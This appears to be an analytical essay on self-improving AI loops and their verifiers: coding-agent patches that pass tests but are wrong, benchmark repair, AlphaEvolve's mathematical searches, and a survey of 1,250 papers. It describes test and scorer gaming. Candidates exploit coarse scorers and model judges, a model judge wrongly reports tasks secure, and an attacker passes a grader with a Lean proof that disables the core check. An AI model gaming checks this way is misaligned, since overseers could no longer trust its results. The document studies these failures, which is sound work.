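Rajan examined what agents produce when they are trying to solve the task rather than cheat the test suite. The sample was 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login service. It considered most of the other differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results. In a newer training set from Nvidia, 2.3% of patches were judged wrong. No person checked these verdicts.

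The share of passing patches judged wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. On the DeepSWE benchmark, 542 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. After three model reviews, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, less than 1% of all passing patches, and calls this a lower bound. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it used different attempts and a different rule.

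Software maintainers judge code on more than whether it passes tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. They may reject some for style or poor fit with the rest of the code rather than for wrong behaviour. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the result doesn't show what they could achieve with another round of feedback.

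Training suites also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set. When a test seemed to require something the task didn't mention, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task as written but differed from the official fix on that point. If the tests rejected the patch, the task counted as faulty. The audit found 1,091 faulty tasks, or 48%, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of them. Models again judged whether the rejected patches were valid.

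### Repairing the verifier

Some maintainers now repair these suites on a large scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of a benchmark's 731 tasks. Rajan reports that this took engineers 404 hours. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

Letting a model do the repairs introduces new errors. A model wrote tests to block known wrong patches, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the official fix. In a run without that check, a model acting as judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were now secure, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was.

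People may also have to repair the verifier while a loop is running. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of training tasks during one training run. Among the public collections, one revealed the official fix through the code's version history and another returned the names of hidden tests. The number of fixes partly reflects how closely the developers looked. A good result from such a run can't be credited to the loop alone, because people kept changing what it was optimising.

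### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In many mathematical searches, the verifier can compute exactly how good a candidate is. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a system that searched for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. The language model wrote only a function that ranked the points. Fixed code then added points in that order and skipped any that would complete a line. Every result was therefore a valid cap set, and the verifier only had to count its points. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

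FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others.

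In most of these searches, the evolving programs were search methods. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of the result. Programs that explore widely tend to win early in a run, while those that make small refinements tend to win later. A program that wins late may therefore be useless when started from scratch, and the final result often depends on many programs run in sequence.

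### How long the gains lasted

Georgiev and colleagues measured how quickly runs beat a published bound on one problem. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat it much sooner than runs with two, but cost more in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but was still the most economical choice, at a few dollars in total. A run may keep improving long after it beats the bound, so these timings don't show when runs stopped improving. Other researchers have since improved on some of AlphaEvolve's earlier records, so those runs had ended short of the best possible result.

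A system can stop improving before it reaches the best result it is capable of, as AlphaEvolve did when searching for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set in a q-by-q grid must contain, for every point in the grid, the rest of some line through that point. The goal is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, and it immediately found sets that left out a number of that order. For q = 10,201, that is about 11 times as many, ignoring constant factors. The model and the scorer were the same before and after the hint.

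### Exploiting the scorer, and the work of preventing it

Some candidates exploited the scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues mention scorers that checked a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scorer checks only 1,000 points, a candidate can gain an advantage by dipping below zero between them. When the scorer relied on a cheap language model, candidates also exploited that model's mistakes.

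A scorer can also be correct but too coarse to guide the search well. In one problem, the goal was to find cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of the touching cylinders, which doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without meeting. The distance score improves with each small step.

Much of this design work falls to people. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, and that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right, because the first covers the initial set-up and the second includes revisions after seeing early results. In effect, people ran a second loop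 around AlphaEvolve, testing and improving the verifier.

### Results in use, and the missing failures

Google has used some of the programs AlphaEvolve produced. Chen and colleagues list faster code for matrix multiplication, better scheduling in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Later projects applied the method to the layout of code in large data centres and to computing on encrypted data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the encryption project's database, which accepts only correct programs with high scores. Adoption is good evidence that a program is useful, but it doesn't show how many other searches produced nothing worth using.

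Open successors have reached similar results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It may have had an advantage because its developers knew which results were attainable, and the Nikodym case shows how much that can help. In a fairer comparison with two other open systems, where all three had the same budget, it won on six of nine problems.

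The published record consists mostly of successes, which makes these loops look more dependable than they are. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of beating a record. A team that makes 40 runs has an 87% chance of at least one success, and a paper about only the successful run would make the method look reliable. Georgiev and colleagues are an exception, because they report every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve failed.

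### Searches that end in a checked proof

A good score on many examples doesn't prove a general result. Georgiev and colleagues proved one for one of their problems, which concerns Kakeya sets. In a finite grid, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's score was the average relative size of its sets across many grids, where the number of positions along each side was a large prime p.

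In three dimensions, it found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The previous bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is small. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived the formula and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then wrote a version of the proof that the proof assistant Lean could check.

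The researchers checked Deep Think's proofs for four and five dimensions by hand, and the four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof. Even in three dimensions, the search for the construction used a numerical score, and the proof checker ran only at the end.

In other systems, the checker's results guide every round. Chen and colleagues cite LEAP, which writes proofs in Lean, and KVerus, which verifies Rust programs. Both repair their proofs over many rounds with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one. A finished proof is evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't show how reliable the loop is, because it doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

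The software around a proof checker can also have gaps. On one task in the Terminal-Bench 4.1 benchmark, Rajan's attacker got past the grader with a Lean proof that contained a command to switch off Lean's core check.

### The survey of 1,250 papers

Chen and colleagues looked for patterns across the whole field. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by what the system improves:

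| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its answers and its harness | 393 |
| Its weights, through training on its own data or rewards | 340 |
| Its verifier | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

They also asked who confirms an improvement. A person may review every change, people may audit the results of an automatic check, or there may be no human review. Nearly all the papers describe loops with an automatic check and some human oversight. The sorting was approximate because it relied on keyword rules and one person's corrections. The proportions also partly reflect the search terms, since the team added 379 papers on topics that its first search had covered poorly.

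One of the systems they describe, A-Evolve-Training, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks and four rounds with no person in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new highs while the external score stayed flat. The system responded by treating a high development score as a warning sign about a candidate. This is a rare record of a loop correcting for drift, but it comes from a single run, and the system could detect the problem only because it had access to an external score.

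### Stronger verifiers and stronger gains

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests and other results of running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. They observe that the strongest demonstrated improvements tend to come from loops whose verifiers rank near the top. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and the survey has no common scale for comparing the gains.

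A good verifier may well cause larger gains, but other explanations are possible. The strongest verifiers exist in mathematics and programming, where models also have plenty of material to learn from and gains are easier to demonstrate. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that verifiers that are easy to run make experiments faster and easier to publish, which would fill the literature with successes from those fields.

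Some of the evidence in the survey also fits the pattern poorly. In a cited study by Lin, models trained on code with a genuine right-or-wrong reward improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Chen and colleagues base the bottom of the ranking on DeVilling's experiment, which mainly measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

Controlled comparisons can separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of the subject, but their results so far conflict. Stricter filtering clearly helped in Zhang's experiment, while stronger tests made almost no difference in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.
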